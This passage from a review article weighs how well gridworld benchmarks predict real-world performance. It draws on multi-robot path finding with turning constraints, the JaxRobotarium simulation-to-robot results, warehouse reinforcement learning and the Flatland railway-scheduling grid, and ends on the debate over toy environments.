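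Yan, Li and their colleagues ran such plans for thousands of robots in a physics simulator to test whether the grid's score, the total number of steps, predicts how long the robots take. It does so fairly well. A formula using only the number of steps was off by 18% on average. Adding the number of turns cut the error to 7%, and adding further features, such as how many pairs of robots must wait for each other, cut it to 3%.

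Planning with more accurate models of the robots also reduced execution time. Taking turning into account cut it by 27 to 33%, and modelling speed and acceleration as well cut it by a further 17 to 20%. A fast, approximate planner with an accurate model beat a planner that found the best possible solution for the simple grid. However, modelling turns reduced the number of robots that a planner could handle by up to 40%.

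Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, explain why turns cause problems for one popular fast planning method. When a higher-priority robot needs an occupied cell, the robot there has to move away and may have to push a third robot, and so on. The method assumes that each robot told to move is gone by the next step, but a robot that has to turn first is still there, so the chain can jam. Their repaired method plans for up to 1,000 robots within seconds. In simulations of the plans being carried out, and in a case study of a flexible factory, planning with turns got the whole fleet to its goals sooner than classical planning did. They also ran their method on physical TurtleBot4 robots.

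*Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates warehouse fleets of up to 2,000 robots that keep receiving new goals, respond late to messages and sometimes get no valid plan in time. Replanning more often helped only on some maps with many robots, although on a perfect grid it should help by keeping the plan up to date. Each new plan starts from the robots' expected positions, which are never exactly right, so frequent replanning can add errors instead of removing them.

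The same paper warns that tests on idealised grids can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. That is plausible, but the experiments don't run each comparison on both an idealised grid and the realistic simulator, and one earlier grid result held up in the simulator. A study on an idealised grid had found that planners should sometimes let robots move on after reaching their goals, instead of assuming that they stay put. In the simulator, this again helped on a warehouse map with few possible goals, but elsewhere it made little difference or did slight harm.

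### Learned policies on real robots

Those planners are rule-based. For agents that learn, *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful evidence. It rebuilds several grid tasks for the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use over the internet. The tasks include level-based foraging and RWARE, a grid warehouse in which robots fetch shelves and bring them to a workstation. The new versions have continuous motion, robots that must steer, and a safety layer that changes any command that would cause a collision. The team retrained the agents in this simulator, so it transferred the tasks from the grid but not the policies.

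They trained four algorithms on eight tasks and ran the best policy from each on the robots five times. QMIX and PQN both learn to predict the future reward of actions. The table shows the reward in simulation, then on the robots, for the three tasks closest to the grids.

| Task | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 6.2 / 5.2 | 6.2 / 5.2 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 6.6 / 11.0 |
| Predator-prey | 44.0 / 14.0 | 4.0 / 36.0 | 14.0 / 6.0 | 52.0 / 28.1 |
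| RWARE | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In six of the eight tasks, all except predator-prey and RWARE, the algorithm that did best in simulation also did best on the robots. QMIX came last in simulated predator-prey and first on the robots, but five runs with such variable results are too few to establish a reversal. Jain and colleagues attribute the gaps between simulation and robots to interaction. The prey is a program that reacts to the robots, and a small difference in position can send it the other way, after which the simulated and real runs have little in common. They note that a simulator that is accurate for one robot may still be inaccurate for a team.

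Training with random noise in the robots' actions helped in predator-prey, but less evenly than the paper suggests. PQN's score on the real robots rose from 16.0 to 46.7, while QMIX's fell from 26.0 to 18.0. That fall is part of the reason QMIX's simulated and real scores moved much closer together.

Other tests stop short of a working warehouse. In *PRIMAL* (2018), Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues tested learned path finding in a factory mock-up with a mix of real and simulated robots. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) found that QMIX did best on RWARE, that default settings failed because rewards were so rare, and that larger warehouses remained a problem. It then moved the agents to a 3D simulation, where they delivered packages, but did not test them on physical robots. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) trains robots in a detailed physics simulator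 with simulated laser sensors instead of a grid. Even there, a robot automatically gets the finished part when it reaches a machine, much as a MiniGrid agent picks up a key.

### Trains

*The FLATLAND Framework* (Schneider, 2025) describes Flatland, a grid for railway scheduling in which each train is an agent with a station to reach. Each cell holds a type of track, which determines where a train entering from a given direction can go next. Agents can receive a local view or the whole map.

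Flatland has a clearer route into practice than most gridworlds. According to *Flatland-RL* (2020), Swiss Federal Railways adapted some of the best methods from a 2019 Flatland competition to its own scheduling data. Germany's Deutsche Bahn built its first planning prototypes on an early version of Flatland, then moved to a more realistic simulation. The Swiss methods may not have been learned, since reinforcement learning, according to the paper, still needed more research to become a solid alternative to classical optimisation.

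Later German work has kept the multi-agent approach but dropped the grid. *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), from the German rail digitisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes agents that produce detailed schedules for planning and live dispatching. According to *AI traffic management of the future*, the programme also tested a mixture of AI and classical optimisation on the real network around Magdeburg.

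Pitane Blue (2023), a transport news site, reported that a Deutsche Bahn AI tool had avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on the suburban trains of Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main region. That figure comes from daily service, but from a different tool with no clear connection to Flatland. Deutsche Bahn's *AI in dispatching for a more modern railroad* (2024) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to give dispatchers suggestions, so people still make the decisions.

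### The argument over toy worlds

The best argument for small grids is that they are experiments, which aren't expected to resemble the world outside the laboratory. They are easy to control and quick to repeat. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran their control tasks 10 times each and couldn't tell the methods apart. With 100 runs they could, and the extra runs took little computing. Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs on full Atari. Small tasks also let them find their result about the loss function with little computing, so they needed only one compute-heavy check.

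The counterargument is that control is of little use if the grid leaves out what matters. Nobody could have discovered the penalty for turning in a world that has none, however many seeds they ran. A grid may also fail to test what its designer intended. The audit of cooperative benchmarks, for example, found that memory did not help in any of the kitchens. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues recommend MiniGrid for the early development of an algorithm and harder worlds once it is mature. That is sensible advice, but many papers stop after the first stage.

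Critics can also argue that gridworlds mislead researchers by rewarding the wrong work, which is worse than wasting their time with noisy results. Researchers spent years finding shorter plans for robots under the assumption that turning took no time, but an approximate planner with a more accurate model of the robot beat the optimal plans from the simpler model. A researcher testing on MinAtar might have dropped a component that was useful on Atari. Findings about teams are especially vulnerable, because a small error in how a partner or prey moves affects everything that follows.

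This objection is serious, but it isn't specific to grids. Rankings change from one Atari game to the next, StarCraft agents won battles without using their observations, and Labiosa and Hanna's robots did better after training in a less realistic simulation. In path finding, researchers kept the grid but added a facing direction and a turning action, both of which MiniGrid has had from the start, and recovered most of the lost time. But it took a physics simulator and real robots to show that turning was missing. A small world can therefore be a good place to work on a problem only after someone has checked outside it what the problem consists of.
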